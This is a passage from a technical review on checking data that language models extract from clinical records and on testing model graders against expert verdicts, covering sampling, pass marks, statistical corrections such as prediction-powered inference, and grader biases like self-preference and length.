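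Sondhi, a co-author of the 2023 replication, now argues that VALID gives too little information about the analyses a customer will run. Even if the survival curve matches, an estimate adjusted for age, stage and other fields can be wrong, because errors in those fields interact. Datasets with the same F1 score can also differ in bias. In both rows of this invented example, the model finds 80% of the patients with a condition, and 80% of those it flags have it, so F1 is 0.80.

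| Patients with the condition | Recorded "yes" who have it | Recorded "no" who have it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 900 (2%) | 78 points |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 points |

A difference in average outcomes would shrink by 22% in the first case and by 40% in the second.

Sondhi proposes that the vendor publish how the true values relate to the extracted ones in its test set. With a single field, the customer would divide the estimated effect by the difference in the last column, so an effect of 0.30 in the second case becomes 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. With several fields, the customer would use a matrix instead, which also accounts for errors that occur together. In the first set of simulations, this correction removed nearly all of the large biases. It was less reliable when the size of the errors depended on the patient's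 characteristics, and it doesn't work if the errors depend on the outcome.

A customer can also run a small replication. In the contracts example, a lawyer could read 100 randomly chosen contracts, work out how much the company spends with suppliers that can cancel within 30 days, and compare the result with the table's answer for the same contracts. This tests the table on the question the company wants to answer. The company should decide beforehand how large a gap it would accept. Estevez, Benedum and colleagues set no general pass mark, and they note that one proposed elsewhere (finding over 85% of cases, with over 90% of those flagged correct) had no empirical basis.

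### When the reference data are wrong

All these comparisons treat the human-extracted data as correct. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption at a German radiotherapy department. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the notes of 100 prostate cancer patients and filled in up to 61 fields for each. The answer key was a research database that staff had filled in during routine work. A medical physicist checked its entries for the ten patients in the final test and found that about 7.5% needed correcting.

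A perfect model scored against uncorrected entries like these would seem to be wrong 7.5% of the time. If a model's errors were unrelated to the staff's, and it was wrong 4% of the time, it would seem to be wrong about 11% of the time (0.04 × 0.925 + 0.96 × 0.075 = 0.109). A model that repeated the staff's mistakes would score better than one that read the notes correctly.

The model matched 83.6% of the largely unchecked entries for the first 90 patients and 83.8% of the corrected entries for the last ten. Agreement was hardly higher with the corrected entries, though ten patients are too few to settle the matter. These results therefore don't justify subtracting 7.5 points from any measured error rate.

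Staff and the model can both be wrong about the same field. The database had no date for 24 patients' first ECOG score, a rating of how well someone copes with daily life, but the model supplied one. The scoring counted all 24 as the model's errors. A review found that the staff had missed a date in the notes in 23 cases, but that the model's date was right in only 14.

It helps to count the types of mismatch separately, as Nachbar and colleagues did. In the final test, the model's value differed from the answer key's in 8.6% of fields. In another 5.5%, the model gave a value where the key had none, and in 2.0% the model missed a value that the key contained. If nobody has checked the key, its gaps will show up among the fields where only the model gave a value.

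*Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), a study of patients' social circumstances, reviewed 78 apparent errors by a model and found that 23 were faults in the answer key or the scoring. But reviewing disagreements alone can only raise the model's score. Finding fields that are wrong in both the model's output and the key also requires checking a sample where the two agree.

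### Having people verify the extractions

A team can have people correct a model's work instead of comparing people with the model. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, tested this with two residents, a fellow and a medical student at a New York hospital. Each searched ten patients' charts by hand and, for another ten patients, reviewed values that the open model MedGemma had extracted, with the supporting passage highlighted in the notes.

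| | By hand | Reviewing the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The improvement was largest for facts scattered over several notes. The patients had a median of 279 notes each, so nobody could have read them all in nine minutes. At the median times, the 1,716 patients in the hospital's full database would take about 270 hours by hand and 100 with the model.

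The confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about 10 to 32 percentage points. It is probably too narrow, because it treats the answers as independent when they came from only four people. One clinician wrote the answer key. Neuse and colleagues checked the key against cases where independent reviewers agreed, but report 81% consistency in one place and complete agreement in another.

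It is also unclear how much the people added, because the study doesn't report how accurate the model's values were before anyone reviewed them. In a separate test on a different set of fields, MedGemma alone averaged 92% on nine fields. Its overall average was only 69.3% because three more fields, for which it extracted nothing, counted as zero. That lower figure makes people and the model seem equally inaccurate apart and much better together. Someone repeating the study should also score the model's values before review.

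Reviewers also couldn't see or correct the model's omissions, because the screen showed only the values it had found. Neuse and colleagues want a future version to let people add missing values, but someone would still have to search the chart to find them.

When a dataset is too large to review in full, people can audit a sample. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, three doctors compared extracted values with the source text. They needed at least 171 cases for each section of the summaries to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within six points. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.8%. The team stopped changing the extraction process before the audit and did not correct the errors the doctors found, so the audited records still represented the rest. Changing the model or the prompt afterwards would have required a new audit.

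## Testing a model grader against experts and correcting its scores

A model grader that works well on school essays may be poor at judging contract reviews, so anyone using one has to test it on their own outputs and criteria. The test compares the grader's verdicts with experts' verdicts on a sample and measures how often the grader is too lenient or too harsh. People can then use these error rates to correct the grader's scores for outputs that no expert has read.

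### Drawing the test sample

Serious failures are often rare, so a small random sample may contain hardly any. Suppose a model grader passes 900 contract reviews and fails 100. The firm's lawyers read 50 from each group and find 2 bad reviews among the passes and 40 among the fails.

The grader passed about 31% of the bad reviews in the full set. The sample contained 42 bad reviews, of which the grader passed 2 and failed 40. Each pass in the sample stands for 18 reviews and each fail for 2, so the full set contains about 36 bad reviews that passed (2 × 18) and 80 that failed (40 × 2). Without this weighting, the pass rate would appear to be 5% (2 of 42). Anyone who samples one group more heavily has to weight the results like this.

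Even the 31% is uncertain. It depends on just two bad reviews among the passes, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 60%. The lawyers need to read more of the passed reviews, because every failure the grader missed is among them. Reading more of the rejected reviews would hardly help. The extra reading should focus on passes where failure seems likely, such as reviews of unusual contracts or reviews that a second model grader rejects. These extra reviews need weights too.

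Sampling by subject keeps common cases from crowding out rare ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* drew three items at random from each of 53 conditions, 159 in all. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the grader's error rates may differ for other models.

Choosing carefully which outputs experts grade can also save their time. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) first collects cheap grades from several other models. It then draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and picks the one on which the tested grader's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole dataset. Experts grade only that subset. Compared with random selection, this method cut the average error in the grader's estimated agreement with experts by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer expert grades. It saved up to $1,042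 on one medical dataset. However, it estimates correlations between ratings, not how often a grader passes bad work, and it works only if the other models are a good guide to where experts would disagree with the grader.

The firm should split its graded sample before anyone adjusts the grader. With 200 expert-graded reviews, it might use 80 to improve the prompt and keep 120 for a single final test. A prompt tuned on one set of reviews will usually do worse on new ones. If the grader fails the final test and the firm revises it, the next test needs new reviews.

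### Setting the pass mark

A macro F1 of 0.75 might be excellent or poor, depending on how well experts do on the same criteria. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians judged whether each response met its criteria, and a further review settled their disagreements. The physicians scored 0.756 against each other on a balanced F1, and the researchers used this score as the reference line for model graders.

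However, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled verdicts. A grader that scored 0.80 would beat the reference line but agree with the settled verdicts less than either physician did. The physicians had an advantage because their own verdicts helped to form the settled ones, so a fair reference line is probably somewhere between the current one and their scores. Comparing each physician only with other physicians' verdicts, as in the evidence-traceable benchmark, removes this advantage.

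The same benchmark also had a written pass mark. The grader would pass if its macro F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is too easy to meet with a small sample, because fewer items make the interval wider. Requiring the whole interval to be above a minimum would be safer.

The people running the test should choose the mark the grader must reach before they see any results, because they may otherwise settle on one it has already reached. If the grader will approve work, they should also set a limit on false credit. For example, the firm might require the grader to pass no more than 5% of bad reviews. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the grader to reject about 60 bad reviews in a row (0.95⁶⁰ is just under 0.05).

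Results for each criterion show where a grader goes wrong. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had assembled the answers from known parts, so the right verdicts were certain. The grader got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, nearly all by giving credit for points that were missing. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so it would make sense to rewrite those five first.

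Zhu also shows that some popular reliability statistics can't replace expert verdicts. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate stronger answers from weaker ones. It was nearly the same for the grader's verdicts (0.522) as for the error-free ones (0.523). In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were.

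Results for each subgroup of outputs matter because experts may be less consistent on some than on others. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the same 82,500 criteria for 11 models. The macro F1 between the groups fell below 0.6 in only 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model grader, GPT-5.1, scored 0.78 against one group and 0.74 against the other, so whether a grader passes can depend solely on which experts it is compared with.

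### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a formal way to decide whether a model can replace a human grader. They ask whether the model represents a panel of people at least as well as a member of the panel does, after allowing for the model's lower cost. The test has six steps:

1. At least three people grade the same items independently. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough, and 30 is the minimum for the standard calculation.
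2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, how well that person and the model each match the rest of the panel.
3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count towards both shares.
4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
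5. A t-test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share. If it is, the model beats that person.
6. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half the panel, which means two people out of three.

To see what passing means, suppose three lawyers and a model each mark the same 100 criteria. All four agree on 70. On another 15, the model agrees with two lawyers and disagrees with the third, and each lawyer is the odd one out five times. On the last 15, the model disagrees with all three lawyers.

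The model matches the other two lawyers better than lawyer A does on 5 criteria, worse on 15 and equally well on 80. The model's share is therefore 0.85 and lawyer A's is 0.95. The expert allowance lowers lawyer A's share to 0.75, so the model wins (p ≈ 0.01). The figures are the same for the other two lawyers, so the model passes, even though it disagreed with a unanimous panel on 15% of the criteria. With an allowance of 0.15 instead of 0.2, it would fail.

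A pass therefore means that any loss of accuracy from using the model instead of an expert is small enough to accept for the saving. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because their time costs most, but mistakes in expert work may also do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons to consider. A firm that uses a grader to approve contract reviews should probably choose a small allowance.

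They tried the test on ten datasets with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. Nine of the datasets had at least one model that passed, but results often differed between qualities within a dataset. In a set of skin-lesion images, every model tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape. Each criterion or quality therefore needs its own test.

A poor model grader can pass the test when most of the human verdicts are the same. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, people gave one set of summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small model, Mistral 7B, also gave mostly top scores and passed on consistency, although its scores across all four qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The paper suggests giving more weight to items with rarer verdicts. A careless or inexperienced human panel also makes the test easier to pass, so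 a published result should include who was on the panel and how well they agreed.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to German law exams. Each of 45 solutions received three blind reviews from a pool of five reviewers. The main model grader's kappa with the reviewers was 0.60, and two model graders from different companies passed the test on the human-written solutions. This is encouraging, but each reviewer graded only 27 solutions on average. The benchmark also mainly grades solutions written by models, and passing the test on human-written solutions is weaker evidence that a grader is reliable on those.

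Often no single group of experts has graded every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) needs only three verdicts per item, from anyone in the pool. It draws many random samples of items, replaces one of the three human verdicts on each item with the model's, and measures agreement before and after. The model passes if the test rules out, at the 5% significance level, a rise in disagreement of 10% or more. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

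About 100 items were usually enough for the test. Across 20 datasets, 35% of the 201 pairings of a model with a dataset passed with a standard prompt and 47% passed with each model's best prompt, though picking the best prompt after seeing the results favours the models. Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions against known labels on one set of photographs. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Even random verdicts can pass when people hardly agree, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

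### HealthBench's test of its grader

HealthBench tested its grader more simply, by comparing the grader's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the cases described earlier. Most of those cases have verdicts from only two physicians, too few for either version of the annotator test. GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is near the top of the range that Borgohain and Mariathas give for physicians scored against each other, 0.57 to 0.73. That range comes from scores for separate conversation themes, while GPT-4.1's score covers all themes together.

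A later check was less favourable to model graders. *JHealthBench-L* reports that, on 52 of the HealthBench conversations, newer graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the original physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. The sample is small, but here the graders and the physicians judged the same cases.

A bigger limitation is that the test covers only the 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to just one conversation each, and graders may do better or worse on those. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to health searches, used the GPT-4.1 grader with HealthBench's prompt unchanged. About 85% of the study's 41,180 criteria were conversation-specific, so the physician test is only indirect evidence that the grader marked them correctly.

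### Graders that repeat themselves

It is much easier for a model grader to repeat a verdict than to reach the correct one. Norman and colleagues tested this with 21 model graders from nine companies, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 verdicts. They used three public sets of paired answers. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench which answer its creators marked as better.

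Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated its own verdicts but depended heavily on the order of the answers. It scored 0.988 for repeatability and favoured one position by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured a position by only 0.2 points, so even the results for a closely related model are a poor guide to a model's position bias.

Norman and colleagues also found that a grader's rank depended heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. When the answers swapped places, the graders' median rate of changed verdicts was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder test. A grader tested on easy contracts may therefore be much less dependable on difficult ones.

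On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every grader. The study attributes this gap to agreement by chance, but chance can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% raw agreement, which would give a kappa of 0.77 at the study's chance rate of one third, but its reported kappa is 0.51. Ties probably account for much of the gap, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

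The study proposes a minimum protocol with five steps:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure as the main result, with raw agreement beside it.
2. Show the grader each pair in both orders and report how far it favours one position.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with the temperature at zero and stored replies turned off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
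5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that the preference for one position is below 10 points before calling the grader reliable.

These checks are sensible for a general-purpose grader that compares answers. They aren't enough for specialised work, because the protocol doesn't require testing the grader against experts in the field or on the outputs it will mark.

Another check is to change an output and see whether the verdict changes when it should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven model graders judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed what the claim asserted, for example by extending it from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators confirmed the direction of these substantive changes. The graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the wording-only edits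 but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. These results are partly due to the study's design, which set the cut-off between verdicts so that wording-only edits would rarely change the verdict.

A firm can easily run the same check by changing "one month's fees" to "one year's fees" in a correct contract review. If the grader still marks the liability cap as correct, the grader or the prompt is faulty. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so they shouldn't count towards the error rates used to correct a score.

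### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grader passes 70% of a model's outputs. Some of those passes are bad outputs, and some good outputs are among the fails. Let t be the share of good outputs that the grader passes (the true pass rate), f the share of bad outputs that it passes (the false pass rate), and s the share of all outputs that are good. The overall pass rate p is then

p = t × s + f × (1 − s)

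Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (p − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. In this invented case, it reverses a ranking:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, p | 0.70 | 0.65 |
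| True pass rate, t | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False pass rate, f | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share that is good, s | 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% | 0.45 / 0.70 = 64% |

The grader passes 54 of Model A's 60 good outputs and 16 of its 40 bad ones, so 70 of 100 pass. Model A looks better only because the grader passes more of its bad outputs. This could happen if Model A's mistakes are harder to notice, or if the grader favours models from its own family.

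The correction can make the comparison less accurate if the firm measures t and f once and uses them for both models. With a shared false pass rate of 0.30, the corrected scores would be 67% for Model A and 58% for Model B. Model A, the worse model, would then lead by 8 points instead of 5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. Model graders marked two models' answers to exam questions that had an answer key, so the true scores were known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the grader.

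| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the formula made a wrong result much worse and gave it an interval that excluded the true value. Separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The underlying problem was that the grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a t − f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

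The formula divides by t − f, so a small difference magnifies every error in the measurements. If t equals f, the grader passes good and bad outputs equally often and the formula has no answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also states this condition. Even a moderate difference requires many expert verdicts. If Model A's f of 0.40 came from 40 bad outputs, its 95% interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.55. That uncertainty alone would put the share of good outputs anywhere between 43% and 69%, so Model B's lead would be far from certain.

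The formula can also give impossible answers. If a grader with a false pass rate of 0.40 passes only 30% of a new batch, the estimated share of good outputs is −20%. Some software would report this as zero. A negative estimate may just be noise, but it could also mean that the new outputs differ from those in the test and the firm needs to measure the error rates again.

### Prediction-powered inference

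Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, doesn't need t or f. It measures how far the grader's average is from the experts' on a small sample and adjusts the full result by that amount. In an invented example:

1. The model grader marks 2,000 of Model A's outputs and passes 70%.
2. Experts grade a separate random sample of 200 outputs from the same model and pass 61%.
3. The grader marks the same 200 and passes 72%, so it is too generous by 11 points.
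4. Subtracting 11 points from 70% gives an estimate of 59%.

The same calculation can start from the experts' figure:

estimate = 61% + λ × (70% − 72%)

With λ = 1, this gives 59% again. A newer version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A good grader gets a λ near 1, while a useless one gets a λ near 0, which leaves the experts' 61% unchanged. A bad grader therefore does less damage here than in the formula, where it makes the divisor small. With Model A's error rates, λ would be about 0.57 and the estimate 59.9%.

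A bad grader also adds little information. With the invented error rates, 200 expert verdicts on Model A combined with unlimited grader verdicts would be as informative as about 280 expert verdicts alone. For Model B, where the grader's false pass rate is lower, the same combination would be as informative as about 400.

Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal, the uncorrected scores and the formula with shared error rates both wrongly put Gemma behind, while the PPI++ intervals included the true difference. On biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at three times its true size, and its interval missed the true value. In cases like this, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method with the most attractive answer.

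The method fails if the experts' sample isn't a random part of what the firm wants to measure. If the sample contains extra failures, the calculation needs weights, as in the example with 1,000 reviews. If Model A gets an update after the experts have finished, the old adjustment may no longer apply. A new model generally needs its own expert verdicts, which is the main drawback compared with reusing t and f. Neither method can fix a mistake that the experts share, because both treat the experts' verdicts as correct.

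### Using bounds on the grader's errors

With very few expert verdicts, the measured t and f can be far from the true values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the effect of these errors by restricting each rate to a plausible range. The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but their experiments still used a small set of expert verdicts to set them.

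Suppose experts find 20 bad outputs and the grader has passed 8 of them. The measured false pass rate is 0.40, and the method would allow values from about 0.29 to 0.53. It sets a range for t in the same way. A program then searches within those ranges for the values of s, t and f that make all the observed verdicts most probable, including the grader's verdicts on the thousands of outputs no expert has read.

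Shen and colleagues deliberately use narrow ranges, accepting some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from sample to sample. Each range is a 75% interval, so the true rate will be outside it about a quarter of the time. With two independent ranges, at least one will miss the true rate about 44% of the time (1 − 0.75²). The tradeoff is worse when the bounds come from a different kind of output, because they may then exclude the true rate every time.

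The gains are modest. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, so the typical error was up to about 5% smaller. Sorting outputs by the grader's confidence and estimating the error rates separately for each group cut the mean squared error by up to 30%, or the typical error by up to about 16%. The gains were largest with the fewest expert verdicts. A firm with 20 graded outputs would probably gain more from asking its lawyers for another 50 verdicts than from changing the method.

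Whichever correction a firm uses, it should publish the uncorrected pass rate, the grader's error rates with their intervals, and the number of expert verdicts behind them. It should also say whether it measured the grader's error rates separately for each model. A corrected score only estimates how many outputs are good. If the firm estimates that 60 of Model A's 100 contract reviews are good, it still doesn't know which 16 of the 70 that passed are bad.

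## Systematic errors of model graders

A grader's random errors mostly cancel out over many outputs, but a bias doesn't. Suppose a grader's score for each contract review is off by about 10 points in a random direction. The average over 400 reviews will typically be off by only half a point (10/√400). If the grader also adds 4 points to every review that one model wrote, that model's average will stay about 4 points too high, however many reviews it grades. Many known biases favour some models over others, so they can change how models rank.

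### Self-preference

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure self-preference through false credit. They take the criteria that a model's outputs fail and find the share that the grader marks as met. Then

ratio = false credit rate for the grader's own outputs / average false credit rate for unrelated models' outputs

Models from the grader's own family don't count as unrelated. A grader that wrongly passes 30% of every model's failures is lenient, but its ratio is 1, so it shows no self-preference.

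Calculating the ratio requires knowing which criteria an output actually fails, so the study began with criteria that software can check. It used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and treated each hidden test of the code as a criterion. Twelve models wrote code and graded one another's. These are the results for five of them.

| Grader | False credit, own code | False credit, unrelated models' code | Ratio |
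|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve, with 97% of its verdicts right, so even a highly accurate grader can have a strong self-preference. The ratio also depends on how strict a grader is with unrelated models. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku gave their own failures false credit equally often, but GPT-5's ratio was about twelve times as high, only because it was much stricter with unrelated models. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two graders were clearly above 1.

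A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve graders judged them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it gave its own code no false credit. On tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's. Harder-to-spot mistakes therefore explain only part of the ratio of 20.

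The remainder may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it the same way when grading. Li and colleagues describe this risk in medicine, where a grader can miss errors that every model in its family fails to recognise.

HealthBench has no answer key, so the reference was a majority vote of five large models from different families. After allowing for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100 and gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points too low, which would add about 6 points to GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120b. The largest shift, nearly 11 points, came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model with the lowest accuracy of the twelve. Both Llama models had ratios well below 1, so they did not favour themselves. These figures may understate the bias, because the reference includes a vote from each grader's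 own family. Without that vote, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rises from 1.54 to 1.67.

Self-grading had the largest effect on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health. For the last two, grading its own output raised a grader's odds of giving undeserved credit about twice as much as it did for criteria with no theme. For communication, the estimate was 6.5 times as much, but with an uncertainty range of about 1.1 to 38. The effect was slightly larger for penalty criteria than for positive ones, so graders were a little more likely to overlook faults in their own work than to credit it with merits it lacked.

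A panel helped a good deal on LiveCodeBench, where a majority vote of five graders from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the changes were within the margin of error. Asking for more reasoning didn't help. Claude Sonnet's ratio on IFEval rose from 0.98 at the default setting to 1.63 at high effort.

### Telling bias from real quality

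A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or the answer may be the best. Where no answer key exists, researchers can separate bias from quality by having other models rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The measure of bias is the average rank that the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

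Models placed their own answers 1.22 places nearer the top than the other graders did. The figure was 1.27 places for both answers from a grader's family, but this average includes the grader's own answer, so it doesn't show a separate preference for other models in the family. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting how often each model ranked its own answer above competitors would have mismeasured its bias toward itself. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other graders usually ranked that answer near the top too, and Claude placed it 0.97 places higher than they did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors, but still placed it 0.73 places higher than the other graders did.

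Hiding the models' names made almost no difference to their bias toward their own answers. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the rubric didn't reduce the bias either. The study's main weakness is that it judges each model's rankings against those of other models. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, and a model that ranks its own answer higher than the others do may sometimes be right.

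*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did include human verdicts. Four families of older open models judged pairs of answers in both orders. This table shows how often answers from two of the families won, counting each tie as half a win.

| | Qwen's answers | Yi's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader from the same family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Average of the other three graders | 54.4% | 42.1% |
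| Difference, in points | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Qwen and Yi show the same bias towards their own families. Across all four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Simply comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others gives misleading figures of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. Adding human verdicts as a measure of quality left the measured bias essentially unchanged, though the two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48).

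Graders may favour answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. On average, each word fragment of an answer was about twice as predictable to a grader when the answer came from its own family. Controlling for predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%, but this correlation doesn't show that familiar wording causes the effect, because good writing may also be more predictable.

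A firm can run the fixed-answer check on about a hundred outputs by having graders from two other families rank them too. A grader that consistently ranks its own family's outputs higher than the other graders do may be biased. The remedy is to use a grader unrelated to any of the models being compared or, if that's impossible, a panel in which no family has extra votes. In Awuni and colleagues' data, 18.5% of results differed from those of a balanced panel when one grader shared a family with one of the two models being compared.

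### Length and style

Longer answers tend to get better grades. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. As in JudgmentBench, longer answers may rank higher partly because they are better.

Padding removes that doubt because it adds nothing useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a standard piece of harmless filler to answers and measured its effect on verdicts. The rate of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models, so a stronger grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

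To test whether a grader rewards length, a firm could add a paragraph of true but irrelevant background to 50 contract reviews and grade them again to see if the scores rise. Ansari and colleagues mention a test in which long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. In the same research, graders preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones, largely because of their length and wording. The same bias could favour a model's memo over a lawyer's. Text inside a graded document can also influence the grader's verdict.

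A quick way to test a grader that compares outputs is to show it the same answer twice. Any preference must come from something other than quality, such as the order effects that Norman and colleagues found. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two models 102 pairs of identical answers under two sets of instructions, and neither ever showed a preference. But under the stricter instructions, one of the models chose the better of two different answers only 58.8% of the time. A grader that called everything a tie would also pass the test, so passing doesn't show that a grader is good.

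### Gaps in field knowledge

A fluent clinical or legal statement can be wrong in a way that only a specialist would notice. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors, such as a dose a hundred times too high, in answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. The rubric score often stayed the same because no criterion mentioned the changed fact. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

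Criteria that state specific facts help because they give the grader knowledge it may lack. Farrow and colleagues also used detailed rubrics to score 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer scored higher 79% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Removing the fact-checking criteria lowered this to 66% and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. But someone has to foresee an error to write a criterion for it. Checking answers against retrieved medical sources caught some of the unforeseen errors but also flagged some of the original answers.

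Graders also need to see the evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct runs by AI systems working in simulated hospital records. A grader's score is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of the matching correct runs it flags. When six graders saw only the final answer, they scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Showing them the system's actions helped, and adding the data returned by the hospital records raised the score by a further 0.39. The graders averaged 0.75 when they saw the full run.

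Misreported clinical values were the hardest errors, with an average score of only 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine contained a statement that the reported value contradicted the record. A passing verdict with an error described in its explanation is a clear warning sign, and a person can find such cases by reading a few dozen explanations.

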